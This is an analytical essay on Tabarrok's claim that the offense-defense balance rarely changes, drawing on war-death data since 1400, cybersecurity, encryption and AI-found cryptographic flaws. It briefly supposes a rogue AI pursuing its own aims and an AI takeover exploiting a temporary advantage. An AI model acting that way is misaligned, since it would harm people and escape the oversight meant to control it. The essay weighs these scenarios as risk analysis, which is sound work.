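# Maxwell Tabarrok's argument that the offense-defense balance rarely changes

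## The essay's argument and the offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance compares the resources needed to attack something successfully with those needed to protect it. A conflict is offense-dominant if attacking takes fewer resources and defense-dominant if defending does. Political scientists developed the concept to explain why states arm and fight. People who worry about artificial intelligence have since borrowed it to ask whether AI will help those who want to do damage, with malicious software, drones or engineered pathogens, more than it helps everyone else stop them.

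Maxwell Tabarrok, a doctoral student in economics at Harvard University who writes the Substack blog Maximum Progress, thinks the fear is mostly misplaced. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) argued that earlier technological revolutions did little to change the offense-defense balance and that AI probably won't change it much either. He published the essay on 9 December 2023 on his blog, on LessWrong and the EA Forum (two discussion sites where the dangers of AI are a regular topic), and on the Progress Forum, a smaller site about economic and technological progress. The replies are much longer than the essay, and much of the disagreement is over what "balance" means.

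### A ratio between two opponents

The modern idea of an offense-defense balance goes back to the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma". Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, counted it among the most influential articles on international relations of the previous 25 years. In a security dilemma, a state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbors less safe, so they arm too. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worse when technology and geography favor the attacker.

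Jervis asked two questions about any situation. The first is whether a defender must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar an opponent spends on forces that could attack. This matters most for arms races. If fifty cents of defense cancels a dollar of offense, each round of arming provokes a smaller one and the race dies down. The second is whether it is better to strike or wait, given the forces both sides already have. This matters in a crisis, because a side that gains by moving first has a reason to move as soon as tension rises.

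Critics later complained that the balance had no agreed definition and could not be measured. In response, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A high ratio favors defense. They thought the critics had exaggerated how hard the balance was to measure.

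Each offense-defense ratio applies to one attacker, one defender and one objective. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a more recent essay from the blog The Course Correct, illustrates this with three cases involving invented countries, in which the attacker, Countryland, always has the same weapons. In the first, Countryland wants half the territory of mountainous Nationplace, and the attack would cost it three times what Nationplace must spend to stop it, a balance of 3:1 in favor of defense. If Countryland wants all of Nationplace, the ratio drops to 1:1, because the defenders have a small population and would have to spread it over the whole country. If Countryland attacks Stateground, which has long exposed coasts, attacking costs half as much as defending, a ratio of 1:2.

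Now suppose Nationplace has built its whole military for attack and can seize half of Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland would need to spend to hold it, a ratio of 1:6. If either country might move first, The Course Correct multiplies this by the 3:1 ratio for an invasion of Nationplace to get a compound balance of 3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2. Because this is below one, both countries have reason to prefer attack, even though an invasion of Nationplace, taken alone, favors the defender.

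With a third country involved, a purely defensive project can tip the whole system toward offense. Countryland builds walls that raise the 1:6 balance to 1:1, which improves its compound balance with Nationplace to 3:1. But Stateground has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons, which it has not used for fear that the disease would spread back home. The walls remove that fear. If the balance between Countryland and Stateground falls to 1:50 as a result, the geometric mean of the two conflicts is √(3 × 0.02), or about 1:4. Whether a geometric mean is the right way to combine conflicts is an open question, according to the blog.

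In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, posted on the EA Forum, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) objected to speaking of "the" balance, because the balance is a property of a pair of opponents and a territory, and the world as a whole has no single level of it. Fin Moorhouse, commenting on the essay, listed several things a person might mean by the term, including what it costs an attacker to do a million dollars of damage once both sides have adjusted, whether successful attacks become easier or harder when both sides double their spending, and what it costs to hold or seize some resource. Moorhouse knew of no way to rank technologies on such a scale except by intuition, though the intuition was strong in some cases. For example, bioweapons seem more offense-dominant than fighter planes, because it already takes a great deal of money to prevent most of the damage an attacker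 can do with a little.

Tabarrok's title is therefore hard to defend if it means that some single number has stayed constant. A looser reading is easier to defend. Thousands of attackers and defenders face each other at any time, and perhaps no new technology has shifted enough of those contests, by enough, to noticeably change the total damage. The essay's evidence is about total damage.

### The argument in steps

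Tabarrok does not number the steps, but there are four of them.

1. Technology changed enormously in three domains. Computing power became about ten million times cheaper after the 1970s, armies went from swords and horses to tanks and airstrikes, and the cost of sequencing a human genome fell by a factor of a million.
2. Harm did not change to match. Cyberattacks persist without having overwhelmed the internet, deaths in war per head of world population show almost no long-run trend since 1400, and biological attacks have become neither noticeably more frequent nor more damaging.
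3. The offense-defense balance in each domain has therefore been stable through several revolutions.
4. Anyone who expects AI to upset it therefore carries the burden of proof.

Tabarrok also suggests that the balance is stable because attackers usually have things of their own to defend. He calls this theory underdeveloped and says the essay's main purpose is to show, with evidence, that there is something to explain. The four steps of his argument do not depend on this explanation.

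Tabarrok's forecast is fairly narrow. He thinks small terrorist groups are unlikely to gain the power to take down the internet or destroy entire countries. He still expects the future to look very different from the present. He calls AI the defining technology of the century and expects its large effects to look like those of the industrial revolution. By his account, society has changed almost beyond recognition since the 1970s, but the balance in cybersecurity is about where it was then. He concedes that he could be wrong if there are "threshold effects waiting around the corner" or if AI is unlike every earlier technology, but says either claim would need a lot of evidence.

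This version of the argument doesn't involve guns, although summaries of Tabarrok's view often lead with them. He discusses long-range rifles and the protection of presidents in a late 2024 follow-up, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, by which time his position has changed. There he describes accurate rifles as a massive upset to the balance between assassins and bodyguards, and argues that spending on protection rose in response. On this later account, the balance of costs can shift a good deal while the number of deaths stays low.

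That matters for the move from step 2 to step 3, which infers a stable balance from stable harm. Ben Stewart objected to this inference in the EA Forum comments within hours. He wrote that the figures may well show that shifts in the balance do not drive how often or how fiercely states fight, but they do not show that technology leaves the balance unchanged. How much harm people suffer depends on the cost of attack and defense, how many people choose to attack, how much they will lose before giving up, and what they leave exposed. Any of these can change to offset a change in the others. The distinction may not matter much to someone concerned only with the number of victims, but it matters a great deal for a forecast, because the offsetting has to happen again each time and someone has to supply the resources for it.

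### How much the precedent can carry

If the first three steps hold, Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how strongly a clean record counts against an upset from AI. After n trials in which an event never happened, the rule puts the chance of it on the next trial at 1 in n + 2. Tabarrok names five upheavals in computing (encryption, the internet, e-commerce, social media and smartphones), which would make the chance one in seven. Twenty independent revolutions would make it one in 22, a little under 5 percent. Odds this low would justify betting on continuity in an ordinary forecast, but they are too high to ignore when the outcome might kill a large share of humanity. The "burden of proof" therefore gives skeptics of AI risk an initial advantage, but it doesn't justify everyone else in giving up preparation. Moorhouse's related worry about "risk of ruin" is that if more powerful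 technology makes both better and worse outcomes possible, and only the bad ones are irrecoverable, a series of bets that look good on average can still end in ruin.

The record is also less informative about extremes than its length suggests. In the same discussion, the pseudonymous writer gwern pointed to nuclear weapons that physicists thought feasible but nobody built, such as bombs of several gigatons or "salted" bombs meant to leave lasting radioactive contamination. No sane government has a use for them, so they do not appear in the statistics of war. Perhaps fewer than ten governments have ever been in a position to decide whether to build them, which is a very small sample from which to conclude that nobody ever will. The record is also subject to a selection effect, because nobody would be alive to study it if the balance had ever shifted far enough to end civilization.

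Tabarrok treats threshold effects as a possibility for others to prove, but they would produce much the same record that he cites. A person who cannot afford a weapon at a thousand times their budget cannot afford it at a hundred times either, so the price can fall for decades with no visible result before the weapon becomes affordable. A flat record shows that no such threshold has been crossed so far. Six centuries of averages do not show how far away the next one is, because that depends on particular weapons and what they cost.

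O'Keefe objected to the inference on different grounds, arguing that an AI takeover would require only that one party have a large enough advantage over another for long enough to complete it, even if offense made no lasting gains over the centuries. History has many examples of conquered and exterminated peoples, and the conquerors' later need to defend themselves did not help their victims. This seems right, and it means that "rarely changes" is compatible with much of what the pessimists believe. The objection is weaker against Tabarrok's narrower forecast about small groups, since the conquerors in those cases were mostly states with far more power than their victims.

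### Which precedents apply to AI

All of this treats AI as one more technology among many, and some readers rejected that premise. They said AI is the technology most likely to break the pattern, since it may break far more basic generalizations than Tabarrok's, such as that humans are the ones who invent and design technology. On this view, people who expect AI to change the balance don't bear a heavy burden of proof. The objection weakens the historical precedent, but it doesn't establish which side AI would favor. A technology unlike all others might favor defenders by an unprecedented margin. Showing that AI is dangerous would take a further argument about what it does for attackers and defenders.

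Others instead compared AI to invasive species, new pathogens and the Great Oxidation Event, when microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen that was poisonous to much of the life around them. The biological record is grim, since about 99 percent of all species that ever lived are extinct.

The fullest version of this comparison is in a reply to the 2024 follow-up, which uses foxes and rabbits. In the standard predator-prey equations, with x rabbits and y foxes, the number of rabbits changes at the rate ax − bxy and the number of foxes at the rate cxy − dy. When rabbits grow scarce, the term cxy shrinks, foxes starve, and the rabbits recover, so the two populations rise and fall in cycles. According to the reply, such a balance lasts while change is slow compared with how fast each side adapts, and a large, sudden shift ends it, as happened with the dodo and the passenger pigeon. Another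 reader objected that total extinction is rather hard to produce in these systems. The answer was that wild habitats are big and full of hiding places, whereas local extinctions are common in a sealed jar of plants and insects.

In the equations, the last rabbits survive because foxes need rabbits to eat, a point the exchange did not spell out. A predator with another source of food would not be limited in this way, and an AI system that could run its own power plants and factories would not depend on people either. As long as AI does depend on people, the comparison with foxes is more reassuring than its proponents intend.

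Which list is right depends on the danger in question. Tabarrok opens with a mock social media argument in which one person fears that AI will help a lunatic make a bioweapon, another plans to ask an AI for the vaccine, and a third trusts that good AI will beat rogue AI. In the first two cases, AI is a tool that people on both sides have, so earlier tools are a fair comparison. A rogue AI is a competitor with its own aims, unlike cheaper computers or better tanks, so we can learn little about it from their history.

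Moorhouse took a middle position, conceding more to Tabarrok than most critics did. The precedent from earlier technology "very much points against" the stories in which AI changes the balance, in Moorhouse's words, and the best of those stories are openly unprecedented. Their proponents accept the poor starting odds and then give reasons why this time is different. That seems the fairest way to place the burden of proof. Saying only that AI is strange does not meet it, but a specific mechanism might. Moorhouse offered one, without being sure of believing it. If attack and every part of defense speed up together, neither side gains. But some steps in defense may take a fixed time, because a person has to notice the attack and decide what to do. A week's delay hardly matters when an attack takes a year to prepare, but it may decide the outcome when preparation takes an afternoon. People can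 find out, for each kind of attack, how long those steps take and whether machines can take them over.

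## Deaths in war since 1400

Tabarrok's longest data series is a graph of the war death rate, the number of people killed in war each year per 100,000 of world population, from 1400 to 2013. He sees an almost flat trend, despite a lot of variation from year to year. The rate was about the same in 1640 as in 1940, and he asks whether any theory of the offense-defense balance can explain that. As he reads the graph, no later technology pushed the rate far outside the range it had covered by 1650.

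### Where the numbers come from

Max Roser, the economist who founded the statistics website Our World in Data, made the graph from the Conflict Catalog, a list of 3,708 conflicts compiled by the political scientist Peter Brecke. Brecke tried to include every political conflict that involved an organized group and killed at least 32 people in a year. He counted the deaths of both soldiers and civilians, including deaths from hunger and disease.

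Brecke's catalog has large gaps. According to Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023), he calls it unfinished and can easily believe that it would grow by 20 percent or more. It is least complete for the distant past and for places outside Europe. Where Brecke found no death toll, Our World in Data enters 32, the minimum for inclusion. Most of the missing deaths are probably early, in which case the graph understates the death rate in the early centuries, and the rate may have fallen over periods where the graph looks flat.

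Vox's *600 years of war and peace, in one chart* says that the graph's main line is a 15-year moving average of Brecke's data and stops in 2000. A second line continues with a different dataset that counts only combatants, so part of the apparent drop at the end comes from the narrower definition. The current Uppsala Conflict Data Program series, shown in Our World in Data's *Death rate in armed conflicts based on where they occurred* (2024), includes civilians but leaves out deaths from hunger and disease, so it can't simply extend Brecke's line either. The recent trend is clearer than the exact level of deaths. Our World in Data's 2024 overview, *War and Peace*, reports fewer conflict deaths in recent decades than in most of the twentieth century, with recent increases in the Middle East, Africa and Europe.

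### A flat line on a logarithmic scale

The vertical axis of the graph is logarithmic, so a rise from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as one from 10 to 100. Business Insider's *This insane chart shows how violence has spiked* puts the death rate at about 2 per 100,000 in both 1400 and 2000, 150 in the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, 90 in the First World War and 200 in the Second. In a world of eight billion people, 2 per 100,000 is 160,000 deaths a year and 200 per 100,000 is 16 million. Several readers of Tabarrok's essay objected that this is an odd sort of stability, and one said they would be pretty unhappy if deaths from pandemics rose ten-thousandfold before going back to normal.

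The moving average also lowers the peaks. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, estimate that the Second World War killed about 73 million people in a world of 2.3 billion, or roughly 3,200 per 100,000. That is more than 500 per 100,000 a year over six years of war, but only about 210 when averaged over 15 years, which is close to the value on the graph.

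Tabarrok's two dates, 1640 and 1940, both fall within exceptionally deadly wars. Comparing them shows that wars fought with swords and muskets could kill about as large a share of humanity as wars fought with bombers, at least when the count includes deaths from famine and disease. It doesn't show that war death rates were similar in ordinary years. The low points of 1400 and 2000 do match, but the figure for 1400 is among the least reliable in the series.

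### Whether there is a trend

Researchers disagree about the trend even when they start from similar data. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Peace and conflict across time* (2014) concluded that the share of the world's population dying in conflict each year has, on average, shrunk since the late Middle Ages. Martelloni, Di Patti and Bardi (2018), in *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years*, used Brecke's catalog and found that the number of wars per head of world population had fallen. They thought wars had become rarer but more destructive, and saw little support for the idea that humanity is growing more peaceful. They also found no regular cycles, although Tabarrok calls the series "cyclic". (They assigned all of a war's deaths to the year it ended, which would make the yearly totals look more random than they were.)

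Much of the difficulty comes from the sizes of wars, which seem to follow a power law: the probability of a war that kills x people is proportional to x^−α. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and estimated α at 1.53 for those with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. At that value, about three in ten wars that reach a given size go on to reach ten times that size. With α below 2, the distribution has no finite mean, so a sample's average depends mostly on whether it includes one of the largest wars, and long calm periods are normal.

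Clauset tested whether the relative peace after 1945 needs a special explanation. He kept the dates on which wars began and gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole historical record, then repeated this many times. In reality, 19 large wars (those with at least 26,625 battle deaths) began between 1823 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. Yet 62 percent of the simulated histories, in which the underlying risk never changed, contained a lull at least as long and as quiet. The lull would have to last about another century to become statistically significant. Taken at face value, the model gives a 43 percent chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years.

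Clauset finds it a "profound mystery" that wars looked so constant while population, commerce and weapons changed so much. Tabarrok's puzzle is very similar, but Clauset counts deaths, while Tabarrok divides them by world population. Population grew about sixfold over Clauset's period, so the number of deaths and the rate per head cannot both have stayed level.

The choice of denominator matters in other studies too. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found no decline in the raw size of wars between 1816 and 2007, but a probable decline after adjusting for population. *Is War Less Deadly?*, a chapter of an online textbook, finds no trend in total deaths, but a decline in deaths relative to world population, to the population of the countries at war, and to the size of their armed forces. Clauset dislikes dividing by world population because it assumes that doubling Canada's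 population would make a war in Yemen more violent.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller tried several measures of war in *Only the Dead* (2019) and found no good evidence that any of them had declined. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports his estimate that, if people keep fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13 percent chance that at least one will kill more than 1 percent of humanity in battle within the next hundred years. Some researchers now doubt the power law behind such calculations. If a log-normal distribution fits better, as *Is War Less Deadly?* suggests, ordinary statistical tests work and a decline is easier to establish.

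These studies offer Tabarrok's argument limited support because they could have missed even large changes. From 1914 to 1939 a large war began every 2.7 years, more than twice the rate for the whole period from 1823 to 1939, yet even that is not unusual under Clauset's test. Cirillo and Taleb found that conflicts with at least 5 million deaths were 93 years apart on average, with individual gaps typically differing from that average by 114 years. They concluded that the data are evidence neither for nor against a structural change in violence. If a technology doubled the frequency of large wars, the change might not be detectable in the statistics for generations.

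### What war deaths measure

Even if the death rate has been flat, it is a poor guide to the balance. Cullen O'Keefe, whose February 2024 reply focused on this graph, pointed out that offense-defense theory predicts effects in both directions. States should fight more often when attack is easy, but their wars should last longer when defense is strong, which can kill more people. The First World War, with its trenches and enormous death toll, is an example.

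Fearon found the same pattern over a longer period in Europe. Military historians usually describe the years from 1648 to 1789 as an age of sieges, in which armies struggled to take and hold territory. Great powers fought in 32 wars in those years, with an average of about 152,000 great-power battle deaths per war. Between 1815 and 1913, when campaigns were fast and battles often decisive, they fought in 18, with an average of about 39,000. The median length of these wars fell from four years to under ten months. The comparison of death tolls is slightly circular, because Fearon uses the length of wars as a sign of strong defense, and long wars naturally kill more people. The drop in the number of wars does not have this problem.

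Fearon's explanation is that rulers fear decisive warfare. Suppose a state that controls a share x of its region values it at √x, so losing everything hurts more than winning everything helps. If war brings total victory or total defeat with equal chances, its expected value is 0.5, and the state should accept any peaceful settlement that gives it more than a quarter of the region, since √0.25 = 0.5. If stalemate, with half the region each, becomes a third equally likely outcome, the expected value of war rises to 0.57 and the state will want at least 32 percent of the region to stay at peace. If its rival reasons the same way, the range of settlements that both prefer to war shrinks from 50 percent of the region to 36 percent. In this example, stronger defense makes stalemate possible, which makes war safer for the people who start it and therefore more likely.

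Some of Tabarrok's readers thought the death rate mostly reflects how much loss a nation will bear before it gives up. One suggested a breaking point of about 100 deaths per 100,000 people per year. That number cannot be right, because it comes from a world average that includes countries at peace, and nations at war have often endured far higher rates. The general idea has some support, though. In *What Determines the Duration of War?*, Briffa (2014) used methods from research on animal fights and found that wars last longer when either the winner or the loser is more powerful. This fits a contest of attrition better than one in which the two sides assess each other's strength and the weaker one backs down.

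Medicine also affects how many soldiers die. *Is War Less Deadly?* cites the political scientist Tanisha Fazal, who argues that better battlefield care could account for a fall in deaths. Armies once had about three wounded for every soldier killed, and modern ones have closer to ten. Better care can lower the death rate without making it harder to invade a country.

O'Keefe proposed looking at territory instead. Some theorists expect the number of states in a region to fall when offense is strong, because strong states conquer weak ones. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, whereas O'Keefe is 99 percent confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago held much less than 1 percent. This suggests that conquest has been advantageous over the very long run, although farming, writing and roads also made large states possible,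 regardless of how hard it was to attack. More recently, however, the number of states has grown. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because empires broke up.

A world average also can't show what happened to the losers. If a conqueror killed all 100,000 members of a people in one year, in a world of 500 million, the world's death rate would rise by 20 per 100,000 that year, but a 15-year moving average would rise by only about 1.3. O'Keefe's argument that a temporary advantage is enough to destroy an opponent concerns this sort of event. He added that an advantage likely to disappear gives its owner a reason to attack quickly. Many of the most one-sided conquests also took place outside Europe, where Brecke's records are poorest.

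### Cannon, trenches and tanks

Military history has several clear shifts in the balance that are not recognizable in the graph. In the late fifteenth century, artillery could knock down medieval castle walls. Engineers responded with fortresses designed to withstand cannon, and by the time Vauban was building them for Louis XIV, they had more than made up for the better guns. Frederick the Great complained that a prince could expect a run of victories to win him little more than a small frontier town. Napoleon's mass armies then made attack effective again, and by 1914 machine guns and trenches had made it ruinous. Both Napoleon's wars, which favored the attacker, and the First World War, which favored the defender, were very deadly.

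These cases fit a looser version of Tabarrok's thesis, in which the balance shifts and people eventually restore it. How long that takes is important, and historians disagree about it even for castles. Michael Howard dated the return of strong defense to about 1525 and attributed it partly to muskets, while Vauban's fortresses came more than a century later.

Tanks are harder to classify. They are the usual example of a weapon that favored attack, because of how Germany used them in 1940. Fearon thinks this confuses the offense-defense balance with the balance of power, because Germany had learned to use tanks well and its opponents had not. In the 1970s and 1980s, when both NATO and the Warsaw Pact relied on tanks, analysts generally thought the defender had the advantage in conventional fighting between them. So tanks may always have favored defense when both sides knew how to use them.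 France still fell in six weeks, which illustrates O'Keefe's point about temporary advantages.

The military historian Bret Devereaux has similarly argued that modern firepower makes fixed defenses untenable in a war between rich, high-tech states. A commenter on Tabarrok's essay replied that this looked much less likely after the invasion of Ukraine, where prepared defenders had usually held a strong advantage and attackers had found cities very hard to take.

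If experts can't agree on which side a weapon favors while armies are using it, technology may be a poor guide to the offense-defense balance. Fearon gives three reasons to think so. First, several inventions usually arrive together, and nobody knows how to add up their effects. Second, the same invention can help the attacker in one pair of states and the defender in another. Third, a weapon's effect depends on the tactics and other weapons used with it. Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military tactics, has noted that even conventional bombardments approaching nuclear yields failed to dislodge entrenched infantry in the First World War.

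This skepticism partly supports Tabarrok's forecast, since it is a reason to distrust confident predictions that a new weapon will bring an age of conquest. But it undermines his evidence, because it supports Ben Stewart's objection to inferring the offense-defense balance from the death toll. Fearon's peaceful nineteenth century also depended on rulers who could lose their thrones, so it is a weak precedent for attackers with nothing comparable at stake.

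### The worst wars

O'Keefe's last objection is that the peaks matter more than the average, and that they have been rising. Judging the graph by eye, he saw no conflict above 100 deaths per 100,000 before 1600 and several per century afterwards. Conflicts above 20 also seemed to have become steadily more common. This is compatible with Tabarrok's claim that the range was already set by 1650, because the Thirty Years' War took place between 1600 and 1650. Whether the peaks have risen therefore depends a good deal on whether the comparison starts before or after that war.

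A longer record makes the rise less certain. Cirillo and Taleb's list goes back to the first century. By their middle estimates, China's Three Kingdoms wars in the third century killed about 19 percent of the world's population and the An Lushan rebellion in the eighth killed about 5 percent, compared with 3 percent for the Second World War. These early figures are very uncertain. The estimate for An Lushan was long based on tax censuses, and part of the apparent drop in population may only mean that there were fewer tax collectors to count people. But if the figures are even roughly right, the wars that killed the largest shares of the world's population took place before 1600.

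One commenter suggested to O'Keefe that the peaks rose instead because later wars involved more of the world, and he accepted this as a good point. The commenter said the English Civil War killed 4.5 percent of the population. In a country with 1 percent of the world's people, a loss of that size adds only 45 deaths per 100,000 to the global toll, spread over all the years of the war. The world wars could kill a smaller share of the people in the countries involved and still produce a far higher peak, because so many countries were fighting at once. If so, the peaks could have risen without weapons becoming more destructive. This explanation is not very reassuring, because a war that reaches everyone at once would not leave most of humanity unharmed, as local wars at different times do.

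Gwern's bombs were never built, and the thousands of hydrogen bombs that governments did build have never killed anyone in war, so nuclear arsenals look harmless on the graph. Fearon counts nuclear weapons as favoring defense, since a state that can retaliate is almost impossible to conquer. A reader of O'Keefe's reply was less reassuring, writing that the technology to make the planet unfit for civilization already exists and that the defense so far has been to persuade people not to use it.

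Cirillo and Taleb tried to allow for wars larger than any on record. Taken literally, their data imply an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more than the world's population. They therefore transformed the data to move that upper limit to infinity, fitted a standard distribution for extreme events, and converted the result back. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people in today's population, the average in the historical record is about 18 million deaths at today's scale. They estimate that the true average is about 37 million, so roughly half the expected harm comes from wars that have not happened yet.

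Survivor selection makes the gap harder to judge, but it can't explain the whole record. A war that killed a third of humanity would have left plenty of people to write about it, and Cirillo and Taleb list none that large. This is evidence that such wars were rare with the weapons of the past, although for nearly all of that period nobody had weapons that could kill that many people in an afternoon.

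## Cyberattack and cyberdefense since the 1970s

Great wars come once or twice a century, but people attack computers every day, so a change in the offense-defense balance should be easier to see in cybersecurity than in the history of war. Computers still catch viruses and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until someone pays), but Tabarrok points out that these have never threatened a large share of the internet's economic output. Every major country has teams for both attack and defense, and none has gained a decisive advantage. Tabarrok asks what someone in the 1970s would have predicted if told that by 2020 terrorist groups and lone psychopaths would carry more computing power in their pockets than IBM had ever produced. They would presumably have expected attackers to overrun everything.

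The only figure Tabarrok gives for effort is the growth of the US military's cybersecurity budget, about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020. This is faster than the economy grew, but he thinks it roughly matches economic growth plus growth in the share of the economy that is online.

One reader doubted that a lack of computing power ever held attackers back. Breaking into a well-run network used to take skilled people, and cheaper processors did not reduce the cost of hiring them. If so, attackers gained far less from the ten-million-fold fall in the price of computing than its size suggests, and it is a weak precedent for AI, which turns computing power directly into skilled work.

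### The spending figure

Tabarrok gives no source for the 4 percent, and no public budget series seems to go back far enough to supply it. The Pentagon first produced a single estimate of its cyber spending, $4.7 billion, for the 2014 budget. GAO's *Defense Department Cyber Efforts* (2011), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how the department gave Congress three figures for 2012 ($2.3 billion, $2.8 billion and $3.2 billion), each of which counted different things. None covered the full cost of attacking or spying on other countries' networks, because the money for that came from classified programs.

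The available figures fit badly with steady growth of 4 percent a year. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, put the Pentagon's cyber request for 2020 at $9.6 billion. Forty years of growth at 4 percent multiplies a budget by 4.8, so the 1980 budget would have been about $2 billion, before the internet existed. The totals for 2014 and 2020 imply growth of nearly 13 percent a year, although they may not cover the same activities. The argument shouldn't rely on the 4 percent figure without a source for it.

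Even a reliable spending figure would be weak evidence about the offense-defense balance. The Pentagon's budget pays for both attack and defense, and the exact amount spent on offense is classified, according to Lawfare, a website about national security law. Companies and hospitals mostly protect themselves with their own money, which doesn't appear in a military budget.

### What a steady level of loss can hide

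Tabarrok's main evidence is that losses have stayed small relative to what is online. A reader of Tabarrok's essay on LessWrong called this "borderline tautological", because people would not put so many valuable things on the internet if they couldn't mostly defend them. For example, a company willing to lose 1 percent of whatever it puts online might put $100 million online and lose $1 million a year if defense is easy. If defense is hard, it might put only $5 million online and lose $50,000. The loss is 1 percent in both cases, though the balance is very different. If defense were hard for everyone, the internet would be much smaller, but it could still be true that viruses had never endangered much of it.

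Another reader suggested measuring cybersecurity spending as a share of all IT spending, and was sure that this share had changed. The reader argued that successful attacks mostly happen when people misjudge their own security, so the number of attacks is as poor a measure of the balance as trading volume is of a company's value. Spending seems a better measure than damage, since it includes the effort that keeps damage low. But it still leaves out the things that, as the first reader pointed out, people keep offline because protecting them would cost too much.

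Secrecy makes every such measure less reliable. One EA Forum commenter felt unable to assess the balance because the public knows so little about offensive cyber operations. The public record probably contains too much crime and too little espionage, because criminals who want a ransom have to tell their victims about the attack, while spies try to go unnoticed. Another commenter noted that an attacker loses much less from a failed cyberattack than from a failed invasion. Attackers can therefore keep trying even when they are unlikely to succeed, so a large number of attempts doesn't show that attacking is easy.

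### Encryption

The clearest counterexample to a stable balance is encryption, a part of cybersecurity where the advantage has shifted toward defenders. The same LessWrong reader who called the evidence tautological compared three periods. A few centuries ago, a ruler could hire a single expert and have a decent chance of reading a rival's coded letters. In the Second World War, reading Germany's Enigma messages took elite teams of geniuses, whose success was in real doubt. By 2023, anyone could download free software and be fairly confident that no government could break the encryption itself, though a spy might still get the message through some other mistake.

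Much of this change came from public-key cryptography, which most experts had assumed to be impossible before the 1970s. A user publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret the only key that unlocks it. Two strangers can then communicate safely without first meeting to agree on a code, so a customer can send a card number to a shop on the other side of the world. The security comes from mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. A slightly longer key adds almost no work for the defender but multiplies the attacker's work.

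A second reader concluded that progress in information technology generally favors defenders when both sides have it, and expected AI to do the same. This reader also expected quantum computers to eventually break the public-key systems in common use, but thought new "post-quantum" systems would probably be ready first.

AI sped up the discovery of weaknesses. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency told the operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. In a joint statement with OpenAI three days later, Anthropic (2026) said that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently of the other, to flaws in part of the cryptography on which internet security relies. These are flaws in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. They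 do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, telling people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two most common kinds of public-key system.

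The companies have kept the details secret, so outsiders can't work out what an attack would cost. It may still be far too expensive for anyone to try. But Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect the attacks to improve. Changing systems will not protect messages that an opponent has already copied, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later.

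Defenders were somewhat lucky here, because the people who found the weaknesses told the government and a replacement already existed. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to it by the middle of 2027 instead of several years later. The replacements may also have weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had helped to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, although no working product was affected.

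The encryption example still shows that the balance can move a very long way, contrary to the title of Tabarrok's essay. But it now gives weaker support to the idea that better technology reliably helps defenders, because confidence in encryption in 2023 depended on nobody having found certain mathematics.

### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to the balance if attackers and defenders both invest more. In their model of software, defenders fix the vulnerabilities they find, which are flaws that an attacker can use, so attackers benefit only from those the defenders have missed.

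Suppose a system has 100 vulnerabilities, and each side independently finds any given one with probability p. The attacker finds 100 × p of them on average, and the defender misses a share 1 − p of those, which leaves 100 × p × (1 − p) known only to the attacker. That is about 1 vulnerability when p is 0.01, 9 when it is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.5, and 9 again when it is 0.9. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, because they rarely find the same vulnerabilities, but eventually helps the defender, who finds nearly all of them.

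Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also found it for armies, since a wall along half of a border gives much less than half the protection of a wall along all of it. They did not expect it in missile defense, for example, where doubling both sides' missiles probably just means that twice as many get through, because defenders can't fill the sky with interceptors.

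The defensive end of the curve is harder to reach than the averages suggest, because a single vulnerability can be enough for an attack. When p is 0.99, the attacker in the illustration holds about one vulnerability on average but has a 63 percent chance of holding at least one. That chance doesn't fall below 10 percent until both sides find 99.9 percent of the vulnerabilities.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new vulnerabilities, although programmers do so whenever they write new code. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defense wins in the long run only if defenders can find the large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear. By contrast, the assumption that the two sides search independently makes the model underrate defense. If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, they may find many of the same flaws, and defenders can fix every flaw that both find. This may be the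 best reason to expect AI to help defenders early, but it depends on how much the AI models' discoveries overlap.

Older evidence suggested that attackers and defenders rarely found the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued that attackers were unlikely to have found any particular flaw that a defender found. The most sophisticated study they knew of supported him but did not settle the question. An EA Forum commenter, Marcel D, got a similar result from a simple simulation in which the two sides search a grid for flaws. Multiplying both budgets helped the attacker on a very large grid, because the defender almost never checked the same squares. It made no difference on a tiny grid, where both sides found every flaw and the outcome depended only on who found them first. Marcel D warned that the program might have bugs and advised against relying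 on the exact numbers.

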